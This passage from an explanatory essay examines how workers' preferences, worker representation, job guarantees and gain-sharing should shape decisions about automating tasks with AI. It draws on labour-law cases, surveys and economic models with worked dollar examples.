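The right has gaps, though. In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court considered the case of an employer that let staff use ChatGPT through private accounts in their browsers and published rules for its use. The works council wanted the court to make the employer block ChatGPT. It lost because the employer had no access to the accounts and could not see who used them (Hesse, 2024, *Does permitting the use of AI in employment call the works council*). Hesse expects that company accounts could lead to a different result. An employer can therefore avoid co-determination by giving up control over the tool, though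 few hospitals could do this with patient records.

The larger gap is that the law protects workers from surveillance but not from losing a task they value. If software that interprets test results logs its users, the council can bargain over the logs, but it has no right to insist that nurses keep interpreting the results. It can use its power over the logs to bargain for other things, such as training or a promise on staffing. Lawyers who advise employers resent this, and Luther, a German firm, complains of councils that exercise their rights "solely for the sake of co-determination". If the hospital then cuts many posts, the council can usually force it to compensate those who leave, but not to keep them.

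Works councils may also be unable to use the rights they have. In Austria, which has rules similar to Germany's, councils often make little use of their rights because they lack expertise, according to Eurofound's *Works councils oppose electronic surveillance*. Germany addressed this in 2021 by letting a council that has to assess AI call in an expert at the employer's expense. That doesn't help most private-sector employees, whose workplaces have no council.

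### Whether voice changes technology and jobs

Filippo Belloc, Gabriel Burdin and Fabio Landini studied more than 20,000 European workplaces in *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (2023). Workplaces with employee representation were more likely to use robots and data-analysis software than similar workplaces without it, although many managers expect worker representatives to slow technology down.

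Representation may not be the cause, because successful firms could attract both. *Contested Transparency*, a related paper by the same three researchers and Fabio Dughera, addresses this problem for digital monitoring, the technology that councils have most power to resist. In many countries, a workplace gains a right to representation once it passes a certain size, so the researchers compared workplaces just above and just below that threshold. Those above it used more monitoring. The researchers suggest that workers accept monitoring more readily when their representatives can limit its use. Some representatives may also be too weak to refuse it.

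Neither result shows that the jobs got better. The best evidence on job quality comes from Finland, where a 1991 law gave workers in firms with at least 150 employees a right to representation on boards or advisory councils. *Voice at Work* (2021), by Jarkko Harju, Simon Jäger and Benjamin Schoefer, compares firms above and below that size before and after the law. Productivity rose slightly. Workers were no less likely to quit, and the gains in job security, health and pay were small at most. But the Finnish representatives were a minority who mostly shared information, so the study is weak evidence about councils that can delay a purchase.

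Involving workers in a specific system may matter more than giving them a seat on the board. Adam Litwin's 2011 study of electronic health records at Kaiser Permanente, an American health provider, found larger improvements in clinics that involved their staff more. Well-managed clinics may also be more likely to involve staff, so good management might explain some of the difference.

### The MIT survey in nine countries

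For *Automation from the Worker's Perspective*, the polling firm Ipsos surveyed more than 9,000 workers in nine countries in January 2024. Amazon paid for the survey. The MIT researchers who designed it say they worked independently, but some of their funding also came through a joint MIT and Amazon research programme.

Respondents rated the effect of new technology and automation on five aspects of their own work, from 1 (negative) to 5 (positive). The table gives net ratings, meaning the percentage who answered 4 or 5 minus the percentage who answered 1 or 2.

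| Country | Safety and comfort | Pay | Autonomy | Skills and career | Job security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 32 | 4 | 23 | 37 | 1 |
| France | 29 | 5 | 16 | 23 | 9 |
| Germany | 33 | 10 | 20 | 35 | 11 |
| Italy | 46 | 18 | 40 | 36 | 14 |
| Japan | 34 | 7 | 16 | 25 | 2 |
| Poland | 48 | 17 | 25 | 43 | 49 |
| Spain | 37 | 13 | 30 | 37 | 20 |
| United Kingdom | 29 | 3 | 19 | 34 | 1 |
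| United States | 30 | −1 | 14 | 35 | −5 |

Workers everywhere expected machines to make work safer and more comfortable, but were far less sure of getting a share of the money. Poland's figure of 49 for job security is so far from the others that it may be a misprint, especially since the researchers describe France, Germany, Italy and Spain, which have strong social safety nets, as the most positive on security. After the researchers adjusted for workers' jobs and attitudes, those four countries were no more positive than the rest.

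The sponsor matters most because the five ratings leave out the pace of work and monitoring, two frequent complaints about automated warehouses like Amazon's. A worker whose back hurts less but who now has to keep up with a machine could answer positively on safety and have nowhere to report the pace.

### Feedback and a bonus: the experiment

The survey also included an experiment on about 9,000 of these workers. Everyone read that their employer was about to introduce a technology that would help them do their core work faster and more reliably. They then read the same four comments from imaginary colleagues, one of whom would welcome a machine that took over only "the 20% of my job that I hate". The researchers randomly varied the rest:

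- **Control:** the employer had already made its plan and would release details soon.
- **Input:** managers would collect feedback from each worker and build it into the plan.
- **Bonus:** workers who used the technology to become more efficient would qualify for a higher bonus.

Workers then rated how the technology would affect their jobs. The control group averaged 3.20 out of 5. The bonus raised this by 0.05 points, which is statistically significant but only about a fifteenth of a standard deviation. The researchers estimate from their model that the bonus also raised the share of workers who expected a positive effect on their job security from about 27 to 29.5 percent. The promise of input lowered the average rating by 0.03 points, which is not statistically significant.

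The study had enough participants to rule out all but a trivial benefit from the promise of input, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about −0.07 to +0.01. This matters for employers who hope to win staff over by announcing a feedback exercise.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about real voice. The workers read a few sentences about an imaginary employer, and the researchers suspect that the treatment was too weak. The employer promised only to consult workers on how to integrate the technology, not on whether to buy it. Most importantly, nobody's feedback changed anything. Voice might improve jobs by changing the machine, as the typographers changed theirs, and an experiment that keeps the machine the same for everyone can't detect that. The outcome also measured what people expected from the technology, and someone who is glad to be asked may still expect the same machine.

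The researchers found that workers who felt valued by their employer were more positive about automation. The gap was 0.09 points after adjusting for job satisfaction and many other factors, nearly twice the effect of the bonus. Cheerful people may rate both their employer and automation highly, so this doesn't prove that treating staff well changes their views. But it suggests that workers' response to a promise depends partly on who makes it.

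In McKinsey's 2025 report *Superagency in the Workplace*, 71 percent of employees trusted their own employer to deploy AI ethically, a larger share than trusted universities or large technology companies. In a Pew Research Center survey published a month later, 52 percent of American workers were worried about how AI would be used at work, and 32 percent expected it to leave them with fewer job opportunities. These results are compatible, since a worker can trust a manager to follow privacy rules and still expect the same manager to cut jobs if the budget requires it.

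Experience in 2026 gave workers some reason for doubt. Half of the workers in ZipRecruiter's survey faced higher productivity expectations, and the North Carolina transport employees worried more about jobs and skills after eight weeks with an AI assistant than before. Both groups had enough opportunities to comment but lacked a commitment about what would happen to them.

### Why guarantees and shares change the answer

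A *job guarantee* is an employer's promise not to dismiss workers because of a new system. *Gain-sharing* pays workers part of the money the system saves, under a formula agreed in advance. The MIT bonus instead rewarded individuals for working more efficiently, which could push them to work faster.

In the earlier example, a firm has 200 payroll clerks who each spend five hours a week answering colleagues' questions about pay. Automating the answers would save $1.5 million a year, equivalent to 25 full-time jobs. If the firm cut those jobs, each clerk would face a 25 in 200 chance of dismissal. Suppose that losing the job would cost a clerk $40,000, so each clerk faces an expected loss of $5,000. Suppose also that one clerk enjoys answering the questions and would pay $1,200 a year to keep doing it, while another would pay $1,200 a year to stop.

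| What the firm offers | Clerk who enjoys the questions | Clerk who dislikes them |
|---|---|---|
| No promise | −$6,200 | −$3,800 |
| Job guarantee | −$1,200 | +$1,200 |
| Guarantee and half the saving | +$3,100 | +$5,500 |

Without the guarantee, both clerks say no, and a survey would record the same answer for each. The guarantee removes the risk, so their answers show how they feel about the task. A survey can only ask them to imagine such a guarantee, but here it is real.

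With gain-sharing, the firm divides half the saving among the 175 clerks who eventually remain, which comes to about $4,300 each, and both clerks agree to the automation. The first clerk still likes the questions but will give them up for the money. That is a fair bargain, but the firm shouldn't report afterwards that its clerks wanted the task automated. It should also expect them to ask for the money every year, because they go without the task every year.

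The guarantee costs the firm less than it seems to. If 20 clerks leave each year anyway, the firm can cut 25 jobs in about 15 months by not replacing them. It loses part of the saving during that time, and it must give the remaining clerks enough other work.

In the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement of 1960, the West Coast dockworkers' union gave up rules that had restricted machinery. In return, employers paid about $5 million a year into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed earnings. They promised no layoffs for fully registered longshoremen, but not for casual or partially registered workers, whose work the machines also threatened.

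Most guarantees protect people who already have the job but do nothing for temporary staff, contractors, or the clerks the firm would otherwise have hired. They also expire, and an employer in trouble may break them. A works council or union can make a guarantee enforceable by writing it into an agreement with a date, a list of who is covered and an arbitrator, but only if it asks before the system arrives, while the employer still needs its cooperation.

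## When employers, customers or other workers want something different

An employer can share the savings from automation with workers only if the savings are large enough. A machine may save less than workers would pay to keep the task, or workers may want to give up a task that the firm doesn't expect to profit from automating. Customers, the public and future workers in the occupation can also want something different from what current workers want.

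### Comparing the saving with what workers lose

A simple comparison shows when a firm's choice goes wrong. It uses three quantities:

- *s* is what the firm saves by automating a task, in dollars per worker per hour. It is negative if the machine costs more than it saves.
- *v* is what workers would pay per hour to keep the task, which a choice experiment can estimate. It is negative if they would pay to be rid of it.
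- *k* is the share of *v* that reaches the firm through wages and turnover. If workers lose something worth $3 an hour and *k* is 0.4, the firm bears $1.20 of that, because it has to raise pay or replace people who leave.

Assuming for now that everyone keeps their job, automation benefits the firm and its workers, taken together, when *s* is greater than *v*. But the firm considers its own accounts, so it automates when *s* is greater than *k* times *v*. The table shows two examples with *k* at 0.4.

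| Dollars per worker per hour | Task workers value | Task workers hate |
|---|---|---|
| Saving (*s*) | 2.00 | −2.00 |
| Value to workers of keeping it (*v*) | 3.00 | −3.00 |
| Part of *v* that reaches the firm (*kv*) | 1.20 | −1.20 |
| Firm's gain from automating (*s* − *kv*) | +0.80 | −0.80 |
| Joint gain from automating (*s* − *v*) | −1.00 | +1.00 |

The firm automates the valued task because it gains 80 cents by doing so, although the firm and its workers together lose a dollar. It leaves the hated task to people because the machine costs $2 and returns only $1.20, although automating the task could benefit everyone. The firm wrongly automates the valued task whenever the saving is between $1.20 and $3. If *k* were 1, it would make neither mistake.

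In principle, the two sides could settle this by bargaining. Workers could accept $2.50 an hour less to keep the valued task, which is more than the machine would save the firm and less than the task is worth to them. They could also accept the same cut in return for a machine that does the hated task. But low-paid workers may not be able to afford either deal, and the firm doesn't know what *v* is. *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information* (Valenzuela-Stookey, 2025) treats this as a basic difference between people and machines, because a firm knows what its machines cost but only workers know their own preferences over tasks. Workers who expect to be paid for giving up a task have a reason to exaggerate how much they like it.

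### Why firms bear only part of the loss

Employers' power over wages is only part of the explanation for a low *k*. *Power and Dignity in the Low-Wage Labor Market* (Dube, Naidu and Reich, 2022) models an employer that can hold pay down because workers can't easily leave. The job is worse than it would be in a competitive market, but if the workers all want the same things, the employer still offers an efficient mix of pay and conditions, because it can pay less when it provides a condition they value.

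The mix goes wrong when workers value tasks differently, because the firm adjusts the job to suit the *marginal* worker, the one closest to leaving. Suppose that worker values a task at $1.20 an hour and the average worker values it at $3. The firm can automate the task, raise pay by $1.20 and keep its staff, so *k* is 1.20/3, or 0.4. Workers who love the task may lose far more than $1.20 but stay because they still prefer this job to any other, and the firm doesn't pay for the rest of their loss.

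Dube and colleagues surveyed Walmart workers recruited through Facebook advertisements and asked whether they would leave for various hypothetical jobs. Workers valued a one-standard-deviation improvement in dignity, measured by whether supervisors were fair and respectful, colleagues helped, and people could express themselves, at 6 to 8 percent of their wage. A 1 percent pay cut would raise quits by only about 2 to 3 percent, so Walmart could make the job noticeably worse and keep most of its staff.

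Still, *k* is unlikely to be zero. Using Dutch employment records, Aizawa (2026) reports in *Job Amenity Bundles, Sorting and Monopsony* that firms offering better conditions retain workers at higher rates, and that workers differ widely in which conditions they value. The 0.4 in the example is only an illustration.

When workers don't get what they want, they can also resist in ways that cost the firm money. Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026) describes an AI vendor's survey in which 30 percent of those who admitted to sabotage said they did it mainly because they feared for their jobs. But the survey counted using unapproved AI tools as sabotage, along with refusing to use the company's tools and deliberately producing poor work. Someone who secretly uses a different chatbot may want more AI, so the headline's "nearly a third" overstates the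 resistance.

The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, argues that whether AI raises workers' living standards depends on restoring the balance of power in the labour market, not on the details of AI policy. More power should raise *k*, but only if workers can use it to influence working conditions as well as pay. When Walmart raised its own minimum wage to $11 an hour, Dube and colleagues found no detectable change in dignity or other working conditions.

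### When the saving is only a transfer

Even *s* can mislead, because some of what a firm saves may be money that its workers lose. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) studies jobs that pay more than workers could earn elsewhere, and calls the difference a *rent*. A rent may come from a union contract, a licence requirement, or a firm's wish to keep its staff motivated.

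Suppose a task pays $30 an hour, the person doing it could earn $25 elsewhere, and a machine can do it for $28. If the firm automates, it saves $2 an hour, and the worker moves to the $25 job and loses $5. Together they are $3 worse off, even if the worker doesn't care which task they do, because the firm is spending $28 on work the worker would have done for $25.

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation in the United States between 1980 and 2016 displaced workers from jobs that paid about 35 percent more than the workers' alternatives. They calculate that automation's cost savings raised productivity by 3 percent, but that targeting well-paid tasks wiped out 60 to 90 percent of that gain. These figures depend on their model of the economy and cover a period of industrial robots and office software, before language models.

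Acemoglu and Restrepo don't count extra pay that compensates people for unpleasant work as a rent, and this distinction matters when judging a particular machine. If a firm pays an extra $5 an hour because a task is filthy, a machine that takes over the task saves the firm the $5 and spares the worker the filth. If the $5 is a rent, the worker simply loses it. The firm's payroll is the same in both cases, but quit rates may differ. People seldom leave jobs that pay rents, so they use low quit rates as one sign of rents. A firm that plans to automate its best-paid manual task should therefore check whether workers want to do the task or are trying to get out of it.

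An earlier essay by Acemoglu and Restrepo, *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (2019), gave other reasons why the market may produce too much automation. Tax systems subsidise machines and tax employment. Researchers tend to follow whichever approach is already ahead, and the culture of Silicon Valley rewards removing people from the process. Firms may then adopt "so-so" technologies, which are just good enough to replace workers but hardly raise productivity. Acemoglu and Restrepo conceded that they had no definitive evidence that research money was going to the wrong kind of AI.

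In *WTF is pro-worker AI*, the economist Joshua Gans objects to a call for governments to promote AI that makes workers' skills more valuable. He accepts that markets can fail, as they do when nobody pays for pollution, but wants advocates to identify what the market fails to price, a step he thinks they often skip. Rents and the unpaid part of *v* are two possible answers. Both are reasons to look closely at particular cases of automation, but neither justifies opposing automation in general.

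### Adding customers

Let *c* be what customers gain per hour from having a machine do the task, apart from any change in price. A price cut isn't counted in *c* because it only passes part of *s* on to customers. Automation benefits the firm, workers and customers combined when *s* + *c* is greater than *v*.

Suppose software that interprets test results saves a hospital $2 an hour, nurses would pay $3 an hour to keep the task, and faster results are worth $4 an hour to patients. Automating the task then produces a net gain of 2 + 4 − 3 = $3 an hour. The nurses have a good claim to compensation, but not to keeping the task at the patients' expense.

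Customers can also lose from automation that a firm and its workers both want. Suppose an insurer saves $2 an hour by having software answer complaints, its staff would pay $1 an hour to stop answering them, and customers lose $4 an hour because they can't reach a person. The total is 2 + 1 − 4 = −$1 an hour. But if customers are tied to yearly contracts, the insurer might bear only a quarter of their loss. If it also receives $0.40 of the staff's gain, it gains 2 + 0.4 − 1 = $1.40 an hour. A survey of the staff would show strong support for the software, even though it does more harm than good overall. Hospitals, prisons and benefit offices should be particularly careful, because the people they serve can rarely go elsewhere.

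### What the public will accept

People also have opinions about work they neither do nor pay for. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School surveyed 2,357 Americans about 940 occupations, as the school's AI Institute describes in *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Each respondent rated a sample of the occupations twice, first considering AI as it was in 2025 and then imagining AI that did the job better and more cheaply than people. The share of occupations for which they supported automation rose from 30 to 58 percent.

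Friis and Riley conclude that most resistance to AI is about performance and will fade as AI improves. But they also measured moral repugnance, the feeling that using AI for a job is wrong whatever the benefits. According to the abstract and scores reproduced in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), about 12 percent of occupations were off limits on these grounds. On a scale from 1 to 7, repugnance was 5.91 for clergy, 5.86 for childcare workers and 5.64 for marriage and family therapists, compared with 2.38 for transportation planners and 2.17 for file clerks.

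That leaves about 30 percent of occupations that the public was neither willing to automate nor firmly opposed to automating. Respondents hesitated over jobs such as nuclear reactor operator, sports medicine physician and baker, according to *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026). Using AI as an aid was much less controversial, with about 94 percent support even for the AI available at the time.

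Each person rated ten occupations, so each occupation received only about 25 ratings, and the broad pattern is more reliable than any one job's score. The survey also didn't ask people about automating their own occupation, so it can't show that file clerks want software to do their filing. Riley expects people to be less relaxed once the change is real. Respondents also judged whole occupations, not tasks, so a high repugnance score doesn't mean that a childcare worker wants to keep the attendance records.

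Following public opinion would also protect some workers much more than others. Friis and Riley found that the occupations where people resist AI tend to pay more and employ disproportionately White and female workers. The public was ready to automate some other jobs, including cashier and conveyor operator, before the technology could do them.

*Why (Not) Use AI?* (Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues, 2025) helps explain the refusals. In this survey, 197 people judged whether developers should build particular AI systems. About 84 percent of the answers favoured AI for personal health, such as nutrition advice, but only 59 percent favoured AI that would take over a profession, and 38 percent favoured an AI elementary school teacher. People who rejected a system appealed to a rule, such as that it is wrong to have a machine do this, more often than people who accepted a system. Better test scores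 may not persuade someone who objects to an AI teacher because of such a rule.

In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (2025), Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues had 589 Americans judge 100 uses of AI. Five qualities predicted very accurately how acceptable a use was: whether people saw it as risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural, or likely to reduce accountability. A company can address at least two of these by telling customers when they are dealing with a machine and naming a person responsible for its mistakes.

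In that study, differences between uses accounted for 36.7 percent of the variation in people's judgments. In WORKBank, differences between tasks accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in workers' desire for automation. The comparison is rough, partly because the 100 uses ranged from thanking an assistant to letting AI set criminal sentences. But it suggests that the public agrees about many uses of AI far more than workers in one occupation agree about a task. A poll may therefore settle a question about the public's limits but be a poor way to settle a question about a team's work.

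### Colleagues and newcomers

Workers disagree about automation partly because of taste and partly because of their position. *Positional Technology* (Keum and Wang, 2026) argues that people's reactions to AI depend on their rank within the firm as well as their tasks, though rank matters less in occupations that involve a lot of decisions. A senior accountant may be pleased that software prepares the first draft of every tax return, while the junior who used to prepare those drafts may not be.

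The people with the most at stake may not have been hired yet. Experienced staff have already learned what beginners learn from routine work, so they lose little by handing it over. They may vote to automate it without noticing that they are removing the first step in the career they followed. Future recruits can't vote, and current beginners may not know which dull tasks they are learning from.

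The evidence on how much training newcomers have already lost is thin. *What is really happening to jobs?*, from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), concludes that AI's overall effect on employment is small, but that it may be partly responsible for a tough job market for new graduates. The market could be tough simply because firms are hiring fewer people, without any loss of training.

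Newcomers can also gain from automation that established workers oppose. Software that helps less experienced people make diagnoses lets more people do the work, which makes those who could already do it less scarce. Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted in their 2019 essay that the medical profession would strongly resist AI that lets nurses and technicians do more, if doctors thought it would reduce demand for their services. An employer should therefore ask beginners separately what they want automated, and ask people who joined two or three years ago which tasks they learned most from.

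### Should current workers' wishes come first?

The best argument for giving priority to the people who do the work is that otherwise hardly anyone counts their losses. The firm bears only part of *v*, and customers bear none of it. Workers' losses are also concentrated. If 50 clerks each lose $2,000 a year and a million customers each save ten cents, the totals are equal, but only the clerks will notice.

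Customers are often poorer than the workers whose tasks are at stake, and small savings on food, transport or medicine add up when thousands of firms automate. This is a good reason not to give workers an automatic right to keep a task. The argument is weaker when the saving is mostly a rent, or when the technology is barely more productive than the workers it replaces, because there is little real gain to pass on. It also assumes that firms lower their prices, and a firm making this argument could say by how much.

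If good evidence shows that software reads scans more accurately than a radiologist, the radiologist's enjoyment of the work can't justify missing more tumours. But staff who oppose a system may have noticed errors or losses of information that the manufacturer's trial didn't measure, so the hospital should test their claims before treating them as self-interest. Workers can still have a large say in the design of their new jobs, even when patient safety determines who reads the scans.

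Established workers may describe a wish to keep out competitors as love of the craft. Gans points out that education also makes skills less scarce. Literate people did very well when few others could read and write, yet hardly anyone now thinks universal schooling was bad for workers. So *v* should include the pleasure of doing the work but not the wish to stop others from learning it. Acemoglu and Restrepo's argument about rents doesn't justify exclusion either, because it implies that more people should be in well-paid tasks, not just that those already there should be protected.

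A firm that keeps a task its workers value may lose business to one that automates it, and then nobody gets to do the task. If automation would save $2 an hour, workers who value the task at $3 an hour could accept $2 less to keep the firm competitive and still be better off than if they lost the task. But low-paid staff can hardly be asked to do this, and workers who value the task at only $1 would rightly refuse. An industry-wide agreement, like those in Hollywood, prevents the firms that sign it from undercutting each other this way, but it doesn't protect them from firms abroad or new firms outside the agreement. Keeping the task may also improve retention, which would recover part of the cost.

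Together, the objections refute a general rule that current workers' preferences should always prevail, but not the weaker rule that a firm must count workers' losses in full and explain what outweighs them.

### Four ways to decide

Suppose ten clerks share a task. Six of them would each pay $1 an hour to hand it over to software, and four would each pay $3 an hour to keep it. The firm saves 50 cents an hour for each clerk who uses the software, and wages stay the same unless someone agrees to a payment. The table shows the gain or loss to each party in dollars an hour.

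| Rule | Result | Firm | Six who want it | Four who don't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | All ten use it | +5 | +6 | −12 | −1 |
| Individual choice | Six use it | +3 | +6 | 0 | +9 |
| Veto for those most affected | Nobody uses it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Automate for all, with compensation | No deal, because the four need $12 and the others gain only $11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A majority vote doesn't account for how strongly people feel, so six people with mild preferences can outvote four with strong ones. It suits shared decisions where the stakes are small and similar for everyone, such as which of two acceptable programs to buy.

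Individual choice works best here because the task can be divided. Valenzuela-Stookey describes a more flexible version, in which the firm offers a menu of workloads that leaves no worker worse off, then lets workers swap one kind of task for another at set rates. A nurse might start with ten charts and four home visits, and trade five charts for another visit. Nurses who dislike charting will take the trade, so the firm can learn from their choices what they might misreport in a survey. The model has only two kinds of task and mostly holds wages fixed, but a ward could try the idea with a rota.

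Individual choice fails when one worker's decision changes the job for others. Workers also need to be able to choose privately, as the experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* showed. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) describes a deeper problem. In its model, AI makes satisfactory work much easier, so a firm has to pay more to get people to do excellent work. The firm may respond by replacing well-paid, demanding jobs with poorly paid, undemanding ones. Each worker still gains by using the AI, but their combined use can leave both them and the firm worse off.

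A veto protects people from harms that money can't easily make up for, such as intrusive monitoring or serious danger. In the example, though, it also stops six clerks from getting rid of a task they dislike, and it lets a single holdout demand a lot in return for agreeing. A firm and its workers could agree on a short list of changes that need everyone's consent and use a different rule for other decisions.

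Compensation is the best test when the system works only if everybody uses it. In the example, the deal rightly fails, because automating the task for all ten clerks would cost more than it is worth. If the software instead saved $1 an hour per clerk, the firm and the six willing clerks would together gain $16 an hour, and could pay the other four $12 and still come out ahead. The firm has to actually make the payment, because if it only calculates that it could, the four clerks are still $12 an hour worse off together.

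The payment to workers should cover more than the lost task. The Harvard Business School AI Institute, discussing a 2026 paper by Zoë Cullen, Danielle Li and Shengwu Li, notes that workers may resist when AI shifts knowledge or bargaining power away from them. A clerk whose corrections train the software may lose a future pay rise as well as the task.

None of the four rules includes patients, customers or future recruits unless someone adds them. A hospital could set an accuracy standard that any arrangement must meet, reserve some routine work for trainees, and let its nurses choose among the remaining options.
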